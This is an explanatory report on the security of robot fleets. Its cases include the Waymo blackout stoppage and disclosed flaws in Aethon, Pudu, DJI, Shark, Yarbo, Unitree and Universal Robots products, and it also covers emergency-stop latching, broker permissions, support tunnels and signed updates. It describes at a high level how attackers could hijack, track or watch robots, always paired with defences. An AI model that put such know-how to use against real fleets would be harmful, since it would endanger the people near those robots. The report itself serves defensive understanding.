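A false stop of a whole fleet has already happened by accident. On 20 December 2025, a power failure switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, operated about 1,000 cars. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that staff could not keep up.

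Cars waited in the road, some blocking junctions. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it on Sunday evening, as Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports. Fast Company later reviewed public records of the event, and GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises its findings. Waymo's cars had stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another delayed firefighters by several minutes on their way to the burning substation that had caused the outage. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line.

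Each car's cautious response would have been reasonable for one car on an ordinary day. It caused harm because many cars responded that way at once and there were too few people to release them. If releasing a car takes one person a minute and 1,000 cars stop at once, ten people would need an hour and forty minutes to release them all. A car blocking a fire station might be the last one released.

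An attacker who could send a stop to the whole fleet could choose when to do it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block rescuers after an earthquake or during a fire. Recovery would also be harder than it was for Waymo, which could still direct its cars during the outage and told them to pull over so that it could return them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). A company that had lost control of its command channel might have to send someone to every car.

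Waymo responded with a software update that lets its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce unnecessary stops, but it also relies more on each car's software in cases where the car would previously have requested human help. The company's fleet has since grown to more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities.

### Latching and local reset

An emergency stop should latch, meaning it stays in force after the person lets go of the button or the signal ends. The person who pressed it may be trapped under the robot, and a colleague at the other end of the building cannot know that. Releasing the button should therefore not restart the machine, but only allow a restart through a second, deliberate action. With a local reset, that action has to happen at the robot, where the person taking it can see whether anyone is in the way. The "Resume" button on the MiR250 Shelf Carrier is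 a local reset.

Designers can build the latch in hardware. In a classic circuit, the motors get their power through a relay, an electrically operated switch that needs a current to stay closed. Once closed, the relay supplies that current to itself through one of its own contacts. Pressing the emergency stop button interrupts the current, and the relay opens. Releasing the button does not close the relay again, because the contact that fed it is also open, so someone has to press a separate reset button. As long as that reset is not connected to a computer, no network message can restart the motors.

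A software latch is a value in memory that records whether the robot is stopped. A program sets it when a stop command arrives and clears it when it receives a valid reset. An attacker who controls the program can clear the latch at any time, and an attacker without that control can clear it by sending a reset that the program accepts as valid. This kind of stop still helps against many accidents, such as when a robot takes a wrong turn and an operator halts it from a tablet, but it doesn't protect against someone who controls the software. A technician who presses "stop" on a screen and then reaches into the robot is relying on everyone with access to that software, including any intruder, not to clear the latch.

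Adding a relay does not solve this if software can close it again. The cranes had safety relays, but the researchers still restarted the cranes by radio. On the MiR100, an altered safety program could defeat the button regardless of how it was reset. A stop is secure only if an attacker cannot reach any of the ways to restart the machine.

Requiring a local reset slows recovery, which an attacker who only wants disruption can exploit. If it takes two minutes to walk to a robot, check around it and press "Resume", one person needs 80 minutes to restart forty robots and more than 33 hours to restart a thousand. The attacker can then send the stop again. Operators under that pressure will want a button on the fleet console that releases every robot at once, but an intruder on the console could use it too.

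A site can reduce the problem by basing authentication on how many robots a stop affects. A button on the robot needs no authentication, because it stops only that robot and the person pressing it has to be there. A command that stops the whole fleet should come only from authenticated senders. The two stops can also have different resets, one at the robot and one remote, a distinction VDA 5050 already makes. The remote reset could then restart robots that halted only because of the fleet-wide command, while any robot whose button someone had pressed would stay still until a person came to check it. The robot's own circuit has to enforce this difference, because an intruder who controls the fleet server could change a rule set there.

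## What does control of the fleet console give an attacker?

An intruder on the fleet console can do whatever staff can do there, such as send robots to new places, cancel their jobs, look through their cameras and lock other users out. Each robot's safety controller works separately, so a robot steered towards a person should still stop. But the intruder decides where all forty robots go and gains any access the robots have to lifts and locked rooms.

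An attacker may not need the console, because an order passes through several systems on its way to the robot, and a missing check at any of them can let the attacker in.

### The path of an order

Suppose a supervisor tells robot 17 to take a shelf to the packing station.

1. The supervisor logs in to the console, which is usually a web page. The login should establish who the supervisor is. The page may also hide buttons that the supervisor is not allowed to use, but this protects nothing by itself, because an attacker can send requests to the server without using the page.
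2. The fleet server receives the request. It should check that the login is valid and that this supervisor may give this order to this robot. It has to do so for every request.
3. The server publishes the order to robot 17's topic on the message broker. The broker should check that the sender may write to that topic, and it should let only robot 17 and the fleet server read it.
4. Robot 17 receives the order. It should check that the order came from the fleet server and that it is within limits stored on the robot, such as a top speed or a closed area.

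Four fleets that researchers examined between 2021 and 2026 lacked one or more of these checks.

### Hospital and restaurant robots

Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines and supplies around hospitals. In late 2021, a researcher at the healthcare security company Cynerio noticed odd network traffic from a hospital lift and traced it to the robots' server. According to Cynerio's *JekyllBot:5* (2022), the security checks ran in the user's browser, and the server accepted whatever it received. Someone without an account could create an administrator account, or connect to the server directly and command the robots. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* rates the direct-connection flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

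An attacker could set a robot's course and speed, make it ride a lift, open its medication drawers and switch off its navigation laser. Two further flaws let an attacker plant code in the console's pages that would run in a staff member's browser. Cynerio warns that an attacker could crash the robots into people. For safety reasons, its researchers did not try most of these actions, so they did not establish whether a robot's own protection would have prevented a collision.

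Thousands of TUG robots worked in hundreds of hospitals, but each hospital typically ran its own server, so an attacker would have had to break in hospital by hospital to reach the whole fleet. The hospital where Cynerio discovered the flaws had not connected its server to the internet. Several others had, and Cynerio found that it could control their robots from its own laboratory.

Aethon also had to fix the flaws at each hospital separately. It updated the servers to version 24 and checked the firewall at every site, and robots at some hospitals needed new firmware and an operating system update. CISA knew of no public exploits for the flaws.

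Pudu Robotics, a Chinese manufacturer, makes the cat-faced BellaBot, which carries food in restaurants, as well as cleaning and disinfection robots. Its customers' robots depend on a shared online service. In August 2025 a researcher found that this service checked whether a user had a valid login, but not whether the user was allowed to access the robot. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) reports that anyone with a valid login could list the robots in any shop, change their settings and send them anywhere. A single request could ask for the robots' call history at up to 20,000 shops.

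The researcher guessed that the number of robots was in the hundreds of thousands or more, and the account does not describe a test on a working restaurant's robots. Pudu fixed the service two days after its first reply. The researcher had accused the company of ignoring the reports until its customers complained, but withdrew the accusation on 3 September after a meeting with Pudu. The first emails had not reached the right people, and the company had started on a fix once it saw the report.

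### Robot vacuums

The next two cases involve household robots that use the same kind of message broker as the warehouse. In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller, so he wrote an app with the help of an AI coding assistant. He logged in with his own vacuum's token, a digital key that should have given him access only to that vacuum, but about 7,000 vacuums responded.

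The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes a live demonstration in which one man's laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. Using only the serial number of a journalist's vacuum, he retrieved an accurate floor plan of the journalist's home. The vacuums encrypted their connection to the server, which protected messages from outsiders in transit but not from another customer whom the message broker had let in. DroneXL (2026) reports that DJI's broker had no access controls on its topics, the channels that carry messages.

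Azdoufal said he could also drive other people's vacuums and watch their cameras, and that he had tested this with a friend. DJI had blocked both by the time of the demonstration, so journalists saw him access data from thousands of robots but did not see him control them. DJI acknowledged that the flaw could in theory have let strangers access live video.

DJI fixed the problem on its servers, so owners did not have to do anything. Its first update, on 8 February, missed some servers, and a second followed on 10 February. Between the two updates, DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the problem, about half an hour before the demonstration showed that it had not. DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its own staff found the flaw in late January, before two outside researchers reported it, and that it found no evidence of misuse of customers' data. Azdoufal doubts that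 DJI found it first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Engineer receives $30,000 for exposing a vulnerability affecting 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners*, DJI agreed to pay him for one of his discoveries but did not specify which.

The Shark case gave an attacker more control over each robot. A researcher known as tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum and copied its certificate. Shark's broker, which runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), accepted that certificate for messages to any Shark vacuum in the same AWS region, a geographical area containing a group of Amazon's data centres. Many of the vacuums had a feature that ran commands from the cloud with full administrator rights. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) reports that tokay0 used the first vacuum's certificate to take over a second, of a different model, and watched its camera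 while it drove around. An attacker could also get stored home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. The attacker needed physical access to only one vacuum, as Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) notes, and could buy it.

Over 24 hours in one region, the researcher tokay0 counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 vacuums, or 44%, sent a type of reply that suggests they supported the command feature. tokay0 did not take over these vacuums and ran tests only on ones the researcher had bought. The 673,816 figure is therefore an estimate of how many robots an attacker might have reached in that region, and tokay0 thinks the true number is higher.

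SharkNinja, the manufacturer, received details of the flaw on 11 March 2026. The flaw was still open when tokay0 published it on 13 July, but Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the researcher recorded it as patched a week later. The company made the change in its cloud, so owners did not have to install anything. The vacuums presumably still run commands that arrive through the proper channel. If so, an intruder in SharkNinja's own cloud account could still run commands on them.

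| Fleet | Missing check | Robots exposed | What an attacker could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aethon TUG, 2022 | Server accepted orders and new accounts from people without a login | Thousands, but one hospital at a time | Drive robots, use lifts, open medication drawers, see through cameras | New server version and firewall checks at each site |
| Pudu, August 2025 | Service did not check the caller's right to a robot | Unknown; the finder guessed hundreds of thousands | Send robots anywhere, change settings | Repair of the online service within days of the first reply |
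| DJI Romo, February 2026 | Broker did not limit topics after login | About 7,000 | See floor plans and status; by the finder's account, also drive and watch video | Two automatic server updates |
| Shark, July 2026 | Broker did not limit some certificates to their own vacuum | 673,816 observed replying in one region | Run any command, drive, watch video, read maps and Wi-Fi passwords | Change in the manufacturer's cloud |

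A central service lets an attacker reach more robots than separate servers would, but it also lets the manufacturer repair every robot at once. That helps only if the manufacturer acts quickly. Shark's fix required no work on the robots, but it still came more than four months after the detailed report.

### The missing question

Pudu, DJI and SharkNinja authenticated each user or device that connected, but their services did not check which robots it was allowed to command. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), a penetration tester calls the Shark flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Aethon's server had a more basic problem, because an attacker did not need a login. Unitree's cloud service had the same fault as Pudu's, and gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer. The next section describes a related problem with the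 broker of Yarbo, which makes yard robots.

The fault is easy to miss, perhaps partly because everything works normally for honest customers. A tester with one account and one robot sees the robot obey its owner and the login page reject a wrong password. To find the fault, the tester has to log in as one customer and try to command another customer's robot. A security executive interviewed in Security Boulevard's *That Time a Software Engineer Had Dominion Over 7000 Robot Vacuums* recommends this kind of test.

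Login checks also still fail. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59104* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker bypass the login of the server for UgCS, a drone-control program from SPH Engineering. The flaw, published on 6 November, has a severity of 9.3 and affects versions before 6.2, which fixes it. OffSeq found no reports of exploitation. Rules about which user may command which drone offer little protection if an attacker can log in as a user who may command every drone.

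### A limited permission and an unlimited one

AWS's *Identity and access management* advises giving each device its own certificate and then setting its permissions separately. A permission on the broker can be narrow or wide.

| | Limited permission | Unlimited permission |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 17 may read | Orders addressed to robot 17 | Every message on the broker |
| Robot 17 may send | Reports about robot 17 | Messages to any robot, including orders |
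| A thief with its credentials can | Read its orders and send false reports about it | Watch and command the whole fleet |

In the limited version, one rule can restrict each of a million vacuums to the topics that contain its own name. The broker takes that name from the authenticated connection, so a thief cannot claim to be another robot by writing a different name in the message.

AWS sells an auditing service that checks for the kind of unlimited permission found in the Shark case and rates it critical. Some of Shark's certificates were already properly limited, including the one on the second vacuum in the test. A thief could not have used that certificate to command other robots, but the vacuum still obeyed commands sent with the first vacuum's certificate. Limiting most certificates does not protect a fleet if an attacker can get one without limits.

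It is unclear how the two kinds came to exist. According to The Hacker News, the second vacuum's firmware was several years newer, and tokay0 thinks SharkNinja corrected the permission for new vacuums but never replaced it on older ones. But CyberInsider (2026) describes the second vacuum's firmware as older, which would mean the mistake was introduced later.

### Calculating reach

Suppose an operator has 1,000 robots, each with a credential that works only on that robot. An attacker has a 1% chance per year of obtaining each credential, independently of the others. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10 robots a year.

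Suppose that one shared credential controls all 1,000 robots and also has a 1% chance per year of leaking. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000, which is again 10 robots a year.

If each robot has its own credential, the operator loses around ten robots in a typical year and loses more than twenty in fewer than one year out of 500. Losing all 1,000 would take a thousand independent thefts in the same year, which will not happen. If the robots share one credential, the operator loses the whole fleet in one year out of 100 and no robots in the other 99. Over ten years, the chance of losing the whole fleet at least once is almost 10%.

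In the DJI and Shark cases, individual robots had their own credentials, but at least some of those credentials worked on everyone's robots, a combination found in neither of these fleets. If all 1,000 credentials work this way, an attacker needs only one of them, and the chance that at least one leaks within a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing all 1,000 in a year |
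|---|---|---|
| One credential per robot, limited to that robot | 10 robots | Practically zero |
| Ten groups of 100 robots, one credential per group | 10 robots | Practically zero |
| One shared credential | 10 robots | 1% |
| One credential per robot, each valid for the whole fleet | Almost 1,000 robots | 99.996% |

The example's assumptions favor the shared credential. A 1% chance might be realistic if the credential exists only on a well-guarded server. If every robot carries a copy, an attacker can steal it from any of them, and the risk is about the same as in the last row.

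Dividing the fleet into groups is a compromise for operators who cannot manage a credential for each robot. The chance of losing at least one group in a year is nearly 10%, but losing a group means losing 100 robots instead of 1,000. The calculation assumes that the groups fail independently, which is reasonable for stolen passwords but not for software flaws. Each TUG hospital was in effect a separate group, but every server older than version 24 had the same flaws, so an attacker who broke into one could have used the same method on the next.

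### Defences and what they cost in an emergency

With an ownership check, the server looks up whether the sender's account has a right to the robot each time it receives an order. This would have prevented the misuse of Pudu's service. The check adds almost no burden on a normal day, but the records have to be correct. If a supervisor is called in from a neighbouring site during a fire, the server may reject their order to move a robot that is blocking the exit. Sites can prepare by granting some people temporary rights in advance and making sure staff can stop a robot and push it aside without an account.

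Limited permissions on the broker would have stopped both vacuum attacks. They do not slow down legitimate orders, since the fleet server can still command every robot. For the same reason, limits on the robots' credentials do not help once an intruder controls the fleet server or an administrator's account on the console. If the server fails, the broker will reject a spare unless somebody has already given it permission to command the robots.

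The operator can require a second person to approve any command that affects the whole fleet, so that one stolen password is not enough to issue such a command. This rule would not have protected the TUG hospitals, where an attacker could create administrator accounts and might have approved their own commands. It can also be dangerous if only one person is on duty at night and the robots have to clear the aisles for firefighters. Here too, a site can exempt stopping and require the second person only for moving the fleet, restarting it or changing its settings. An intruder with one password could then still cause a mass false stop, but could not drive the robots.

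A rate limit restricts how many robots one account can reach in a given time. Azdoufal's laptop found about 12 devices per second, while an ordinary customer has one or two vacuums, so even a generous limit would have cut the laptop off almost immediately. The executive interviewed by Security Boulevard recommends flagging or blocking a client that suddenly contacts far more devices than usual, even if a faulty permission check allows the contact. The limit has to apply to the number of robots, not just requests, because a single request to Pudu's service could cover thousands of shops.

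Rate limits are harder to set when a warehouse operator has good reasons to command many robots at once. With a limit of ten robots per minute, an intruder would need 100 minutes to redirect 1,000 robots, which gives staff time to notice, but staff would need just as long to move those robots away from a fire. A control room is most likely to contact every robot suddenly during an emergency, and this looks much like an intrusion. The operator can exempt one emergency account from the limit, but then has to guard that account especially well.

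Of these defences, only limits on the robot itself can still work after an attacker has taken over the console, server and broker. A vacuum that accepts only a short list of commands, such as "start" and "return to the dock", will not reveal its Wi-Fi password to an attacker. A hospital robot could keep a medication drawer locked until a nurse enters a code on the robot, or ignore commands to switch off its navigation laser while it is moving.

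These limits help only if the console cannot change them. This makes them inconvenient when circumstances change, because a robot barred from a corridor will not enter it even when it is the only way out of a burning room. Someone at the robot could override the limit with a physical key, but doing this for forty robots takes time, and nobody should have to walk into a fire to do it. The operator therefore has to decide before an emergency which limits the control room may lift, knowing that an intruder there could lift them too.

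## What do telemetry and remote support expose?

Manufacturers often collect telemetry from the robots they sell, and some keep a remote support tunnel open so their technicians can log in. These connections can extend to every customer's robots, so an attacker who takes them over may reach many more robots than one who breaks into a single warehouse's fleet console.

### Why manufacturers stay connected

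If a warehouse robot keeps stopping in the same aisle, a technician at the manufacturer can read its logs the same afternoon instead of travelling to the site. By comparing reports from different customers, the manufacturer can also spot problems that no single customer could, such as a faulty batch of batteries when one overheats at each of thirty sites. During a recall, it can use the telemetry to find the affected robots and check which have been repaired.

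An attacker can use the same data for other purposes.

| Telemetry | Use to the manufacturer | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Position and maps | Finding out where robots get stuck | Learning where an owner lives or how a building is laid out |
| Camera video | Seeing what confused the robot | Watching people and learning when they are away |
| Serial number | Matching a fault to a production batch | Addressing commands to a particular robot |
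| Software version and active services | Checking who has installed a repair | Picking out robots that still have a known flaw |
| Battery and motor readings | Predicting breakdowns | Working out when the robots run and when they charge |

A customer's router or firewall normally blocks connections from outside, so the robot opens the support tunnel itself. It connects to a relay server and stays connected, and the firewall treats this like any other outgoing connection. A technician who logs in to the relay can then reach the robot, and so can anyone else with access to the relay.

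### The Yarbo mower

Yarbo sells yard robots for about $5,000. Each has a base unit on tank treads that carries attachments such as a mower or a snowblower. According to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*, the mower weighs over 200 pounds and has cameras, Wi-Fi and a mobile phone connection. On 7 May 2026, the security researcher Andreas Makris published flaws that apparently gave him access to every connected Yarbo robot.

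*CVE-2026-7413* (2026), an advisory from AHA!, which coordinated the disclosure, describes an undocumented support tunnel in Yarbo's robots. The tunnel led to a root login, which gives full control of the robot's computer. Owners could not turn the tunnel off in the settings, and it survived factory resets and ordinary updates. GCVE's *Persistent undocumented backdoor access in Yarbo robot* (2026) lists all firmware up to version 2.3.9 as affected.

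AHA! rates the tunnel at 7.2 out of 10 because an attacker also needed a valid username and password, but these were the same on every robot. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7414 Detail*, owners could not change these credentials. Hollister (2026), in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, reports for The Verge that owners could set a new root password, but that every firmware update reset it to the default.

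An attacker could also command the robots without using the tunnel. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) reports that every copy of the mobile app contained the same credentials for Yarbo's message broker. These credentials gave access to the whole fleet's telemetry, which included the robots' serial numbers. An attacker needed only the credentials and a robot's serial number to send it a command.

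As with the brokers in the previous section, any customer's own credentials also worked on the whole fleet, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-7368 Detail* (2026).

Hollister checked Makris's claims with owners. Makris had shown him a map of the robots and could retrieve owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations. Hollister drove to a house in the Silicon Valley foothills and saw a robot exactly where Makris's map showed it. Its owner confirmed that the Wi-Fi passwords were his.

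At another house, with the owner's permission, Makris, who was in Germany, took control of a mower both while it was idle and while it was mowing. With the blades switched off, Hollister then lay down in its path, and Makris reversed it onto his chest, pinning him until Makris moved it off. Because the mower was reversing, the test did not show whether it would have detected a person in front of it.

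Makris also told Hollister that after someone presses the mower's emergency stop button, an attacker can send a command to unlock the robot. A properly latching stop would prevent this. TechSpot reports that Makris could do this, but the test at the house did not include it. Yarbo later accepted his "core technical findings" without mentioning the emergency stop, so the evidence is still Makris's own account.

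Press reports give different numbers of robots, partly because they cover different areas. Makris's map showed around 5,400 in the United States and Europe, while Hollister reports that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. TechSpot also gives about 11,000, with roughly 5,000 in the United States, which is consistent with the map if most of the robots on it were in the United States. Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open your home network* cites roughly 6,000 from Makris's report, possibly an earlier or narrower count. The worldwide total is the best estimate of how many robots the flaws exposed, because the shared credentials worked everywhere. Hollister describes Makris actually driving two robots.

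### Yarbo's reply and repairs

Makris first contacted Yarbo on 12 April. He could not find a security contact, and customer support defended remote access as a safe way to diagnose problems. According to a post in *What information does yarbo have access to?*, a thread on Yarbo's forum, support staff had told an owner that they could see status data and logs but could not drive the robot or watch its cameras. That may have been true of the tools those staff used, but someone logged in as root could do much more, including, according to Makris, view the cameras.

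Yarbo (2026) apologised in a statement the day after publication. The company had temporarily disabled the tunnels and reset the root passwords. It planned to bring back remote support with the owner's authorisation and to log each visit. It defended the software that restored deleted files as a safeguard against accidental damage, but promised to review which files it should protect.

Hollister (2026), in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower*, objected that Yarbo would still keep a tunnel on every robot. The company had claimed that only authorised staff could use the old tunnel, but Makris had shown otherwise. On 9 May, Yarbo's spokespeople argued that removing remote diagnosis would make it harder to resolve safety, connectivity and service problems quickly.

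By Monday Yarbo had changed its mind. Hollister (2026), in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, quotes co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann promising no tunnel unless the owner chose to install one. The installation files might stay on the robot, but they would do nothing until the owner triggered them, and the tunnel would be temporary. Kohlmann expected owners would usually try sending support a log file first.

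Yarbo (2026) then reported an initial set of repairs, and Yarbo announced a second phase with robot firmware 3.13.11 and app version 3.18.6.

| Weakness | What it allowed | Repair, according to Yarbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same root password on every robot | Full control of any robot the attacker could connect to | Old passwords invalidated; a unique password for each robot promised |
| Permanent support tunnel | Login over the internet, past the owner's router | Shared tunnel credentials revoked and relay connections disabled; optional tunnel promised |
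| Same broker credentials in every app | Reading the whole fleet's telemetry | Credentials removed; users receive their own after signing in |
| Broker did not limit users to their own robots | Commanding any robot by its serial number | Permissions for each device and owner |
| Robot's own broker open to the local network | Watching and commanding a robot from the same network | Not named in the repair notices |

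NVD's *CVE-2026-7415 Detail* describes the last weakness. Yarbo's second phase covers a different connection, the messages between robots and the cloud. The repair notices also don't mention the optional tunnel that Kohlmann promised. CISA's 11 June advisory recommends app version 3.17.4 or later, so an owner who followed only that advice could be missing changes from the second phase.

Outsiders have confirmed the flaws much more thoroughly than the repairs. Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec reported the shared app credentials and the missing permissions to CISA, which knew of no attacks using them. As of 8 May, Makris had not been able to check whether Yarbo's changes had locked him out. Kohlmann later said Yarbo was in touch with Makris, and Hollister thought Makris might be able to verify the changes.

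Hollister also points out that owners will find it hard to check whether the tunnel has gone, since Yarbo does not plan to give them the new root passwords. Withholding the passwords is still a sensible protection against attackers. Yarbo has at least published a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* with the security contact that Makris could not find in April.

### A hidden tunnel in a robot dog

Makris and another researcher, Kevin Finisterre, had found a similar tunnel in 2025 in the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. GCVE's *Unitree Go1 Robot Dog Backdoor Control Channel* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-2894, describes an undocumented remote access service called CloudSail. It gave the manufacturer and anyone else with the right access key complete control of the robot.

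Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that anyone who found a public web interface could, without logging in, see where the robots were and watch live video from those online. An attacker could also take full control of a robot if its owner had not changed the default password. The researchers tested the flaw on each other's robots. They found that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon might have been vulnerable at some point, but did not establish that anyone had spied on them.

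According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894*, Unitree invalidated the access key two days after receiving the report. AHA! still advised concerned owners to disable the service on the robot, because the software remained installed and could expose the robot again. Unitree told Axios that it had shut the service down completely and that its newer robots had a more secure version. It blamed hackers for illegally obtaining the management key and said such tunnels were common in robots on the market.

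The researchers showed that the tunnel existed and worked, but not why Unitree had left it undocumented. Makris told Axios that he could not say whether it was an intentional backdoor or sloppy programming. US congressman John Moolenaar called it intentional. The technical findings do not settle the question, because a tunnel built for customer support and one built for spying could use the same software.

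### What the G1 humanoid sends home

The robot security company Alias Robotics studied telemetry from another Unitree robot, the humanoid G1. The robot encrypts this data before sending it, so Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre recorded ten minutes of traffic inside the robot, just before encryption, on 9 September 2025 (*Cybersecurity AI*, 2025).

The robot sent a report every 300 seconds, so the recording can have captured only two or three reports. Each was about 4.5 kilobytes and contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, the load on its computer, and a list of enabled software services. The robot sent the data to two servers, which it connected to within five seconds of starting up. Mayoral-Vilches's longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), places the servers in China. The researchers found no notice to the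 user and no request for consent.

At that rate, the reports add up to about 1.3 megabytes a day, far too little for continuous video. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also give traffic rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second for the two connections, thousands of times more than the reports need. The paper does not explain the difference. These rates may describe short bursts; if they don't, the robot sent a lot of data that the team did not decode.

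The team also found that the robot's microphones, cameras and laser scanner feed data into its internal network, and that it has software for streaming video to the cloud. They call the robot a "trojan horse" and argue that someone could use it to record meetings or map a building, but say they could not confirm this from their limited inspection. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* nevertheless reports that the captured samples included audio and video.

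Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured regular status reports that the owner has not agreed to, but they inferred the surveillance from what the robot could do. They informed Unitree before publishing, and their paper includes no reply from the company. They also found that the internal network doesn't encrypt the sensor data, so an eavesdropper on the same local network could collect audio and video even if Unitree never does.

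### How well can owners limit these connections?

Outbound-only telemetry can mean that a firewall allows only outgoing connections, or that data itself can travel only outward. A firewall of the first kind would not have blocked Yarbo's tunnel, because the robot opened the connection and the technician's commands came back through it. A site can get the second, stronger protection with a data diode, a device that physically cannot carry data back. An attacker who breaks into the manufacturer's telemetry server can then read what the robots send but cannot use that connection to command them.

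This suits a warehouse, where orders come from a local fleet server and the manufacturer only needs to receive fault reports. It is less practical for a mower that its owner drives from a phone. Such robots have to accept remote commands, so the broker's permissions matter more.

Collecting less data limits the damage from a leak. A manufacturer doesn't need an owner's Wi-Fi password to diagnose a motor, and a rough location may be enough for a recall. Yarbo has removed telemetry scripts that it considered unnecessary. But engineers often don't know in advance which reading they'll need to explain a rare fault. They can keep detailed logs on the robot for a few weeks and let the owner send them when something goes wrong.

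A server should never accept a robot's serial number as proof that the sender may command the robot. Leaving serial numbers out of the telemetry would be a weaker fix, because manufacturers commonly print them on the robot or its packaging.

Limiting support access to short periods opened by the owner can greatly reduce the number of robots an attacker can reach. Suppose 11,000 robots each need two two-hour support sessions a year. With permanent tunnels, an attacker who has stolen a technician's credentials can reach all 11,000 at once. If the tunnels exist only during support sessions, the attacker can reach about five robots at an average moment. An attacker who goes unnoticed for a month could still get into roughly 1,800 robots as their owners ask for help, but the manufacturer would have that month to discover the theft.

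The robot itself has to enforce the time limit, like any other limit meant to survive a break-in at the server. For example, it could open the tunnel only after someone presses a button on its case, and close it when a timer runs out. A caller could still pretend to be from customer support and persuade the owner to press the button.

Logs that the owner can read make misuse easier to discover. Yarbo promised a history of remote visits in its app, and it plans to record which staff connected, when, and why. But an intruder with root rights may be able to delete entries stored on the robot, so there should be a copy elsewhere. An intruder using a technician's stolen password would appear in the log as that technician. Since few owners read their mower's logs, an alert when someone connects would probably help more, especially when the owner hasn't asked for support.

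### What is lost without monitoring

An owner can avoid most of these risks by disconnecting the robot from the internet, but the robot then can't receive fixes. Yarbo asked owners of offline robots to reconnect them briefly for the security update, and assured them that staying offline in the meantime would not affect their warranty. Attackers on the internet could not reach an offline mower, but it still had the old shared password when it reconnected.

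A manufacturer that receives no telemetry can't tell how many robots still have such a password. It may also miss an attack that is visible only across the fleet. If three robots at three different sites start moving at night, each customer may suspect a software fault, while a manufacturer with telemetry could see that the commands came from the same account.

Without remote diagnosis, some faults will also last longer. A warehouse can have a technician check a robot that no longer stops reliably, but the owner of a robot mower may have to ship a 200-pound machine or wait for a visit, and may keep using it in the meantime.

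Warehouses can keep many of the benefits of telemetry by monitoring their robots themselves. The fleet server can store maps and video on site and send only fault codes and software versions to the manufacturer. The operator must then detect intrusions itself, which requires staff who know what normal network traffic looks like. A household with one robot mower has no such staff, so probably nobody would monitor the mower if the manufacturer stopped.

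## How can an update pipeline be attacked, and what do signed updates prevent?

Yarbo repaired its mowers by sending them new software. An attacker who took over that update channel could send a malicious update, which can replace the login checks, the stored speed limits and any stop that depends on software on every robot that installs it.

Attackers have already used updates this way against ordinary computers. *Uptane* (Cappos, 2019) mentions the Flame malware, whose operators impersonated Microsoft's Windows Update, and NotPetya, which spread through software updates.

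Signing prevents an outsider from swapping the file on its way to the robot. It doesn't stop someone who adds malicious code before the manufacturer signs the file, or someone who sends the robot an old but genuine version.

### From source code to restart

Suppose the manufacturer of the forty warehouse robots fixes a fault in the navigation software and releases the corrected software as version 12. An attacker can interfere at every stage between the programmer writing the code and a robot restarting with it.

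| Stage | What should happen | Possible attack | Does checking the signature help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Programmers write and review the change | Someone with access adds a hidden function | No, the manufacturer signs it with the rest |
| Build | A server turns the source code into a program | Malware on the server inserts extra code | No, for the same reason |
| Signing | The manufacturer signs the finished file | An intruder gets a malicious file signed | No |
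| Server | Robots look up which version to install | An intruder replaces the file or offers an old one | Against a replaced file, but not an old one |
| Download | The file travels to the robot | Someone alters, delays or withholds it | Only against alteration |
| Installation | The robot checks the file and stores it | The attacker supplies a file that the robot fails to check | Only if the robot makes the check |
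| Restart | The robot starts the new software | Someone has changed the stored copy | Only if the robot checks again at every start |

An encrypted connection to the update server protects the download but none of the earlier stages. In a talk reported by LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Cappos said that the secret key for such a connection has to be on the server. Someone who breaks into the server can therefore pose as the manufacturer.

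Universal Robots' UR+ platform offers hardware and software add-ons from various sellers for the company's robot arms. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2020-10266* (2020), the arms did not check an add-on's integrity when someone installed it. An attacker could build a malicious add-on with the company's development kit, which was easy to obtain, and substitute it for a genuine one on its way to the customer.

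The entry rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 and lists the UR3, UR5 and UR10 arms. MITRE's *No integrity checks on UR+ platform artifacts when installed in the robot* (2020) narrows the affected software to versions 3.3 to 3.12.1 on the CB3, an older controller generation. OpenCVE's *CVE-2020-10266* (2020), a copy of the record with changes up to 2024, lists no vendor fix or workaround. The record doesn't cover newer controllers.

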